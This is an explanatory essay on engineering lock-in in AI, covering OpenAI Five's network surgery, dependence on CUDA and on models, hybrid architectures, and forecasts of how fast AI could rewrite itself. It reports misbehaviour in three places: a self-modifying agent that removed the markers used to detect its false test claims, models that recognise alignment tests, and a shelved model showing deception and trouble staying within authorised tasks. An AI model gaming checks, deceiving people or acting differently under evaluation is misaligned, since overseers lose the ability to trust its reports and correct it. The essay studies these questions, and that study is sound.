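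Conversion reuses the old network's weights in a new design. The new network can give exactly the same output as the old one when the new design is the old one with something added. Suppose two units in a network send the values 4 and 1 to the next layer, which adds them to get 5. An engineer can add a third unit with random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. Whatever the new unit calculates, the next layer multiplies it by zero and still gets 5. Training can then change the zero if the unit is useful.

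This trick doesn't work for removing a part or replacing one kind of layer with another. Engineers can copy the layers that both designs share and train the new layers to imitate the old ones, but the new model only approximates the original.

### OpenAI Five and its replacement

OpenAI used conversion for ten months on OpenAI Five, a network that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The network ended with about 159 million weights. The largest models now have thousands of times as many, so the case is a better guide to the method than to current costs.

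Training began on 30 June 2018, but the task kept changing. OpenAI's engineers gave the network new inputs and actions, and the game's publisher released new versions, one of which OpenAI adopted eight days before a match against the world champions. Training a new network after every change would have cost too much, so the engineers converted the old one each time, a process they called surgery. They did this successfully more than twenty times.

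Adding an input was simple, since its outgoing weights could start at zero. Doubling the network's main layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units was harder because that layer feeds its output back into itself. The new units would have stayed identical if their weights had started at zero, so the engineers used small random values instead, choosing the largest that did not noticeably harm the network's play.

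Surgery could also separate jobs that the same part of the network had been doing together. One part chose both where to walk and where to place wards, items that reveal part of the map, and it often placed wards in the direction the agent was walking. OpenAI split this part into two copies that started with the same weights, so training could then adjust each copy separately.

New actions had to be introduced gradually. A script had controlled "buyback", which returns a dead character to the game for a price. When the engineers gave the network control of it all at once, the network used it badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. The engineers solved this by giving the network control in a few practice games at first, then slowly increasing the share of games to 100%.

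In April 2019, after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play, by OpenAI's count, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The following month, OpenAI began training a new network, Rerun, from scratch with the final design:

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Changed by over twenty surgeries | Final design throughout |
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
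| Computing used to update weights, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

(A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a whole day. Updating the weights made up only about 30% of the total cost, much of which went on playing the practice games.)

If OpenAI had restarted training after each of twenty changes, and each restart had taken as much time and computing as Rerun, it would have needed 40 months and 3,000 petaflop/s-days. Surgery took about a quarter of that time and computing. Berner and colleagues call the comparison naive, since they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. Still, Rerun used only a fifth as much computing as the original and produced a much better player. OpenAI could not have begun with Rerun, because its design included what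 OpenAI had learned over the ten months of original training.

OpenAI Five accumulated something like technical debt. The engineers could not easily remove parts, so they left obsolete inputs in place and set them to constant values. While investigating a failed surgery, one engineer found that replacing 128 leftover weights with zeros made the network win about 55% of games against its previous version, though nobody knew why. OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached, so repeated surgery seems to have done lasting harm.

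The order of changes may also have mattered. Rerun played worse when one item, Divine Rapier, was available from the start, although OpenAI Five had learned to cope with it. The engineers suspected that the difference arose because they had added the item to OpenAI Five's games late, after training the five characters to play fully for the team's success.

### Programs that depend on a model

OpenAI could replace its network without asking anyone because no business relied on it, as businesses do on a commercial model. Sculley and colleagues wrote about older systems, such as those that rank search results or advertisements, but the problems they describe apply to any model whose output other programs use.

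Suppose a model scores a shop's orders for fraud from 0 to 100, but its scores are 10 points too high. The shop has learned from experience to reject orders above 80. The model's makers then correct the error. An order that used to score 85 now scores 75, so the shop accepts it and loses more money to fraud, even though the model is more accurate.

Hyrum's law applies here too, and data dependencies are also hard to find. A compiler can list which pieces of code use each other, but few tools can list everyone who reads a model's output from a file. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. Sometimes a team trains a second model to correct the first one's mistakes. Improving the first model can then make the combined result worse, and progress on both may stall.

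"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" estimates, without measuring, that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of a ready-made package. This glue code can make a package hard to replace even when the model inside it is not. The paper recommends putting a common interface around the package. It also suggests keeping a fixed version of a model's output until its users have tested the new one, though both versions must then be maintained.

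AI companies now sell access to models in roughly this way. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive. If the old model remains available for a while, customers can compare it with the new one before switching.

They can also gain a lot. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic put the cost per task of Claude Opus 5.5 about 40% below that of Opus 5. A company that spends $100,000 a year on the older model would save about $40,000 a year by switching. If adapting and testing its software cost $20,000, it would recover that in about six months, whereas the haulage company needed five years to recover the cost of its new servers.

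Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that almost 12,000 organisations each pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, up from under 1,000 twelve months earlier. Most of them have therefore had little time to come to depend on Claude at that scale, so switching, which is easy today, may become harder.

### CUDA and the cost of leaving Nvidia

Chip-level software is the closest thing in AI to the x86 instruction set. Many kernels rely on CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, introduced in 2006. Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* reports that CUDA lost money for ten years and now has over 1,000 libraries. Ian Buck, who built CUDA, says programs for the original version still run on Nvidia's latest chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that once developers have invested in building for CUDA, it "becomes very difficult to switch"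 (Frenette, 2025, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Explains Why Developers Can’t Quit Nvidia*).

The difficulty goes beyond CUDA. In *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?*, Lattner (2025) argues that researchers and programmers tune nearly everything for Nvidia's chips first. A rival chip has to run the same models and then outperform hardware that a whole industry is optimising for. Translated CUDA code can run on other chips, he says, but never with great performance, because it is tuned to particular features of Nvidia's. Lattner's company sells an alternative to CUDA, and he was writing before AI could do much of this work.

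In August 2025, an AI agent from Nvidia's competitor AMD correctly reproduced only 19 of 30 kernels that experts had written. By November 2026, Anthropic was telling investors that Claude Mythos Preview had taken about three days to do the software work for running Claude on AMD chips, with almost no human help. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* reports that Anthropic estimated 6 to 12 months for the same work, based on its experience with earlier chips.

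The three days of work covered only one model, and only the stage in which it reads its input, which ran "at a useful level of performance". Anthropic has not published a speed comparison with Nvidia's chips. Kernels also suit AI, as finished games do, because an agent can check a new kernel's results against those of an existing one. But the agent needs the actual chips to measure speed, and AMD has been short of them for its own developers.

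Large AI companies had started to move away from Nvidia before AI could write the kernels. Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment* reports that Anthropic trained earlier Claude models on both Google's and Nvidia's chips. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that by October 2025, Claude was also running on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Anthropic also uses AMD's chips and manages all four families as one pool, although some suit particular jobs better.

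The bank JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share of leading AI developers' agreements for future computing has fallen to 39%, from over 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. That seems at odds with Huang's description of Anthropic as "a unique instance, not a trend". Buck argues that AI coding strengthens CUDA because agents write CUDA programs too. He may be right that it brings in more users, but it will also make it easier for them to leave.

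The chips now take longer to obtain than the software takes to write. Anthropic links its recent revenue growth to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, and it has five-year equipment leases for Google's chips. It signed its agreement with AMD in July 2026 and expects the first of AMD's next-generation chips in the first half of 2027.

### Do chips decide which models succeed?

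An AI company that can choose among chipmakers may still depend on features their chips share. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training. Graphics chips, designed for video games, were good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

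Hooker worried that specialised AI chips would make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Her example is capsule networks, which were designed to help computers recognise objects from different angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. A new chip typically cost $30 to 80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it was worth making only if it would be used for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore designed for models that were already popular. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

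The transformer is the obvious candidate today. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and most leading language models still use some form of it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it one piece at a time.

A transformer's central mechanism, attention, compares each piece of text with the others. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and each attention layer also has to store a record of everything so far. Recurrent layers avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but the summary can't preserve every detail. Hybrid models use mostly recurrent layers and keep a few attention layers for looking things up. Raschka, in *Hybrid attention*, gives the numbers for several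 recent ones:

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 36 | 12 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 | 6 |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 for each attention layer | 1 for every 7 recurrent layers |

Three-quarters of Qwen3-Next's layers therefore no longer store a growing record. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, reports that the model did worse than an older, smaller Qwen model, though it had trained on less than half as much text. Its makers kept the same mixture of layers and scaled the model up from 80 billion weights to 397 billion. MiniMax, another Chinese company, reverted from its hybrid design, according to Lynskey's *Beyond Standard LLMs*. Companies can evidently make such changes, and reverse them, from one model to the next.

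Kimi K3 is the largest test so far. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up from 48 billion weights to 2.8 trillion. K3 also drops the usual method of giving a transformer each word's position in the text, and it has new connections between layers that raise the cost of training by about 4%. Moonshot says on its own site, Kimi, that K3 turns computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, although that figure includes gains from better data and training methods.

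Whether these are still transformers depends partly on the definition. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, counts Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with recurrent parts, and some other hybrids as recurrent models with transformer parts. As with ARM, engineers replace one part at a time and keep what still works. Attention may have lasted because looking up exact details is useful, whether or not the chips also helped.

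Hybrids are consistent with the hardware lottery, because they too consist largely of arithmetic that existing chips do well. They still needed new kernels, some of which Moonshot published with K3. An early version of K3 did most of Moonshot's kernel optimisation, so AI may be reducing the work that unusual designs require. But an agent can't make a chip good at arithmetic that its circuits don't suit, so capsule networks might still run badly however well it wrote their kernels.

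### Comparing AI with Itanium and ARM

Four points largely account for the different fates of Itanium and 64-bit ARM, and they can be checked for an AI company's next model:

| | Itanium | 64-bit ARM | An AI company's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside parties who had to act | Software companies, computer makers and customers | Phone makers and app developers | Few to build it, but thousands of customers to adopt it |
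| Access to source | Missing for many customers' programs | App developers had it | Complete for code and data, but weights have no readable source |
| Old and new side by side | Yes, but old programs ran slowly | Yes, at full speed on one chip | Yes, on separate machines |
| Size of the gain | Small or negative for most buyers | More memory and faster phones | Often large, as with K3 |

The comparison with Itanium fails for most of what an AI company changes, because fewer outside parties are involved. The company can decide by itself to replace its training code, data and model design, just as Google could decide to move its own programs to ARM. Chips are the main exception, since the company needs a chipmaker, a factory and usually a cloud provider. Products are another exception, and will become harder to change if customers build up undeclared dependencies on them.

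Access to source helps less with an AI model than with ordinary software. A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training code and data, and training corresponds to compiling. But recompiling a program should preserve its behaviour, while retraining a model changes its behaviour in ways nobody chose. Rerun played better than OpenAI Five but had trouble with an item that OpenAI Five could handle. A high win rate is enough to decide which version of a game-playing network is better, but no single test can decide this for a general-purpose model.

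Running old and new systems side by side is easier with AI models than it was with processors. Itanium needed special circuits or translation to run x86 programs, whereas a customer can send the same question to two AI models and compare the answers. During the overlap, the AI company has to keep some machines serving the old model, and it can't use those machines to serve or train the new one at the same time.

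The size of the gain matters most when a company has to replace something it would otherwise have kept. AI companies often train new models anyway, so they can include a better design without a separate replacement, much as Arm's customers got a new instruction set when they bought a new phone. A new connection between layers that improves a model slightly can then be worth 4% more training, though that improvement alone would hardly justify replacing a finished model. A company that only kept converting its old weights, as OpenAI did for ten months, would have to fit every such change around the existing model.

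## How quickly could an AI rewrite itself?

An AI that took over the company's research would have the same choice between adjusting the existing model and training a successor. Writers were arguing about how long this would take well before modern language models existed, and their answers range from seconds to decades.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000, expected an AI to be able to rewrite itself quickly. He argued that people improve their tools but still work with the same brains, whereas an AI could improve the thinking it uses to find improvements. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he reasoned that this process would either stall or accelerate rapidly, because steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) develops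 his argument using evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. Forethought quotes his view that an intelligence explosion might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question as a fraction in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work on itself, optimisation power grows with its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, the AI's ability doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it rises as fast as the AI's ability, that ability grows by a fixed amount each month. Bostrom was unsure which to expect, but thought a move from human-level AI to superintelligence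 within days or weeks was plausible. Lock-in and a shortage of good ideas would both add to recalcitrance.

Hanson doubts that one AI could pull far ahead of everyone else. He thinks most progress comes from many small improvements that different people and firms make and copy from one another, so an AI improving itself alone would have to outdo all of them together. He also expects a capable AI to need a vast stock of knowledge and skills, which no single clever change could supply. He does not rule out very fast growth, and has suggested that an economy run by machines might double every month or so. But he expects such growth to be spread across the economy, so rapid progress in AI as a whole would not prove him wrong.

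### What AI systems have changed so far

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, rewrote its own scaffold. It began as a simple coding agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model's weights stayed the same throughout. In each round, a control program picked a version of the agent from an archive, had it change its own Python code, and tested the result on programming problems. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, up from 20%. Human developers might have thought of many of the changes, such as better tools for editing files and trying several solutions before choosing one.

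The machine also showed a weakness of automatic tests. In a side experiment, the researchers asked it to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has Gemini models propose edits to a program, runs each new version and keeps the ones that score best. Working on chip-level software, it produced a kernel for multiplying grids of numbers that ran 23% faster than the old one. Gemini models thereby helped cut the training time of later Gemini models by 1%.

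Other tests concern training code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, cutting it from about 45 minutes to under two. Each improvement made training about 4.4% faster on average, so the large total gain came from many small steps, as Hanson would expect. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on speeding up a version that people had already tuned heavily. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, though stronger models have come out since. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain.

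Finding a better way to train depends on choosing good experiments, and AI has recently become much better at this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

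Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no truly new component in any of them, or in any of the experts' submissions. The models mostly combined known methods. TasteVal is evidence of a skill that an AI would need to rewrite itself, but it did not change the models it tested.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

One sign would be faster progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, which teaches a model to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47%.

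The improvement has recently become much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once.

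Loss also does not measure progress from the later stages of training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from those later stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted the same limitation.

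METR spent 11 weeks studying the whole development process at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

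The figure of 1.9 depends on the method. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by treating part of the rise as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. That speed-up came from training models to reason, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. METR saw evidence that made it more confident in its reading, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders cannot check it.

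Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, that pace might not keep rising without more people or computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when it would in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, so that training an equally capable model takes half as much computing. If this lets it find further improvements more than twice as fast, growth accelerates. If it finds them only 1.7 times as fast, the growth rate falls by 15%, because each improvement is added to a base twice as large. This threshold is the dividing line in Yudkowsky's argument between self-improvement that fizzles out and self-improvement that accelerates.

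Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%. They think it has been rising, so they do not rule out that it could reach 15% soon.

### The bottleneck formula

Even a very fast AI may have to wait for slower parts of the process. Suppose a company takes 200 days to develop a new model, with 180 days spent on research and programming and 20 on tests that AI cannot speed up. If AI does the research and programming 100 times as fast, that work takes 1.8 days and the total falls to 21.8 days, so the whole cycle runs only about 9 times as fast.

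In general, if a share w of the work runs s times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

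The formula explains why AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel saved only 1% of training time. It implies that the old kernel took about 5% of the total, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

It may also help to explain the results at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, yet progress was only 1.9 times as fast. If both figures were right and AI caused the whole speed-up, AI would be speeding up about half of the work. But the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews and describes the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) started from a different measure, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as before AI, and inferred only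 that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

The formula assumes that the slow parts stay as slow as before. A company would try to shorten them, and success would matter most for training, which is often the longest wait.

### What retraining does to the pace

The example left out training. If the company also needs 100 days to train each model, its full cycle takes 300 days. AI that does the research and programming 100 times as fast shortens the cycle to 121.8 days, making it only about 2.5 times as fast.

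Tom Davidson examined the effect of such waits in a rough note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He assumes that AI has fully automated AI research, and measures progress in doublings of software efficiency. His median estimate, ignoring retraining, is that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles, but the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

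To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also retrain models in half the time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. It can use that doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing, instead of a better model in the same time as before. The pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings of software.

The delay is small. If the pace doubles after every five doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/5), or about 87%, of the time the previous one took. If the first takes a month, all the later ones together take less than seven more, because the series adds up to 7.7 months. With six doublings, each takes about 89% as long as the one before, and the total is 9.2 months, about a fifth longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate extremely fast. If a single doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise this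 to two, and the total would rise from 2 months to 3.4. (Real software would reach some limit long before it had doubled infinitely many times.)

Davidson also built a toy model in a spreadsheet, and there retraining caused a much longer delay. It starts when an AI capable of doing all the research has just finished a 100-day training run. In the version without retraining, every new algorithm makes the AI better at once. In the version with retraining, half of the computing power goes to research and the other half to training the model continuously with the latest algorithms. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model:

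| Software doublings needed to double the pace, before retraining | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the row for three doublings, the time more than triples, from 5 months to 16, while the first calculation added only about a fifth. The results differ mainly because the two calculations assume different histories. The first assumes that the company has been shortening its training runs as its research sped up. The spreadsheet assumes that research is already about ten times as fast as in 2025, but that a training run still takes 100 days.

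A long first training run is hard to improve on quickly. Suppose the AI's training so far is worth 100 days at the old efficiency. If new algorithms make training four times as efficient, half of the machines can do two old days' worth of training per day, so doubling the total would take 50 days. With a 30-day first run, there is less old training to outweigh, and the delay falls from a factor of about three to about two. The spreadsheet also takes half of the computing power from research, which slows progress further.

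Davidson therefore expects retraining to matter most if AI automates research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. So far the automation has been gradual, but it is unclear whether training runs are getting shorter. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. But the runs may have overlapped, and gw reports that outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

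Davidson's model leaves out several things that would speed up progress. A better scaffold or a more efficient way of running the same AI model takes effect at once. Researchers can keep working while a model trains, and a company can sometimes convert old weights to a new design, as OpenAI did with its Dota player. Davidson also leaves out things that would slow progress. He assumes that a company can always shorten training by using more machines in parallel, and he includes no time for failed runs or for people to check the new model. He concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

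Forethought's later and more detailed model gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. This conclusion holds in a version of the model that includes retraining. That pace would be much faster than recent progress, but much slower than an explosion within days or weeks, which Bostrom found plausible.

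### Can better ideas replace computing power?

Many researchers think limited computing power for experiments will slow progress more than training time will. An AI could propose a thousand changes to the training code in an afternoon, but it would still have to test them, because nobody can reliably tell from reading the code which ones will help.

How serious this is depends on how far thinking can replace computing. Forethought assumes that it can do so to some extent, with

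research = (thinking)^α × (computing)^(1 − α).

If α were 0.5, 100 times as much thinking with the same computing power would produce 10 times as much research. If every idea instead needed a fixed amount of computing that thinking couldn't reduce, the extra thinking would produce no more research once all the computers were in use. Forethought calls its assumption important, and much of its forecast depends on it.

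TasteVal supports Forethought's assumption, at least for small experiments. A model that chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts gets as much from one chip as they would from running it 2.3 times as long. Models can also skip experiments whose results they can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible. But all these experiments ran on single chips, and some methods that work in small models may fail in large ones.

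A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggests that thinking and computing power are both scarce. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their best coding agents for three months. Researchers would be unlikely to give up so much if computing power were their only constraint. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, in computing power or anything else. However, it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in this finding.

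### Testing and safety review

AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can score automatically. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of their tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. This could be chance because there were only four tasks, and the experts had been able to see the scores. Still, real research usually lacks a clear score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than popular forecasts predict, because real work is messier than benchmarks.

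The same data also show rapid improvement. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's evidence is a good reason to expect slower progress than the boldest forecasts predict, but it does not show that progress is levelling off.

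A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because something in the test looks fake. A good result may then be a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use, and running the same test 100 times as fast would not solve this.

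Safety review can stop a model that is otherwise ready. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers still got a new model fairly soon.

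A company can use a model for its own research without releasing it, so a review before release does not necessarily slow self-rewriting. Much of the speed-up that METR described at Anthropic came from unreleased models. To slow the feedback loop, the review would have to happen before the company's own researchers start using the model, or before it trains the next one.

Companies will also be under more pressure to shorten reviews as everything else speeds up. In the first example, testing took up 20 of 200 days, or 10% of the cycle. After AI sped up the rest, testing took up 20 of 21.8 days, or 92%. Halving the testing time would have shortened the original cycle by 5%, but would shorten the faster one by 46%.

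Forethought's forecast assumes no pauses for safety or legal review, so it estimates how fast AI could improve if nobody chose to slow it down. In "Perplexity and Intelligence", OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies agree to pause at common limits, based on loss and other measures, until they can monitor their models better. He thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that research on monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

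Anthropic had set its threshold at two years of progress in a single year. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in its share filing that it has now crossed that threshold and is evaluating the implications. People can therefore use review to slow self-rewriting as much as they choose, but nothing in the technology forces them to keep to that decision.

### Does engineering lock-in add a further delay?

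Lock-in could lengthen any part of the cycle, and how much this matters depends on whether AI can do the extra work. For example, the company with the 300-day cycle spends 180 days on research and programming, 100 days on training and 20 days on testing. Tangled old code might double the time spent on research and programming, or on testing, because people would have to check more things after each change.

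| | People do the research | AI does it 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| No lock-in | 300 days | 121.8 days |
| Research and programming take twice as much work | 480 days (60% longer) | 123.6 days (1.5% longer) |
| Testing takes twice as long | 320 days (7% longer) | 141.8 days (16% longer) |

When people do the research, most of the harm from old code comes from the extra programming it requires. Once AI does the research, that harm almost disappears, and the extra testing becomes the larger problem. An AI could therefore work through a lot of legacy code without much delay, as long as it had good automated tests to detect when it broke something.

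This assumes that the AI succeeds at the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Those systems have to work with many chips, models and products, so lock-in may partly explain the low success rate. They also have to be very fast, which is difficult even in new code, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the two causes. Until agents get better at this work, people will have to do much of it at their own speed.

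Rewriting code quickly could also create new lock-in. By the ripple formula, if an AI rewrote its training code so carelessly that each change required 0.99 others on average, the extra work would cancel a 100-fold gain in speed. But the company could have the AI tidy or replace the code, and each new model is a chance to start with a cleaner design, as OpenAI did when it trained Rerun.

Chips are harder to get around. If an AI discovered a much better kind of neural network that existing chips ran badly, it would have to wait years for new chips or choose a design that suited the old ones. This could rule out some of the largest improvements, though it would not delay every improvement.

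The growing difficulty of finding new ideas may slow progress more than any of this. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. If AI progress slowed in the same way, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether old code or a shortage of ideas was the cause. METR had a better view than most, and its published list of possible bottlenecks at Anthropic included algorithms, computing power for training and for experiments, and data, but not old code.
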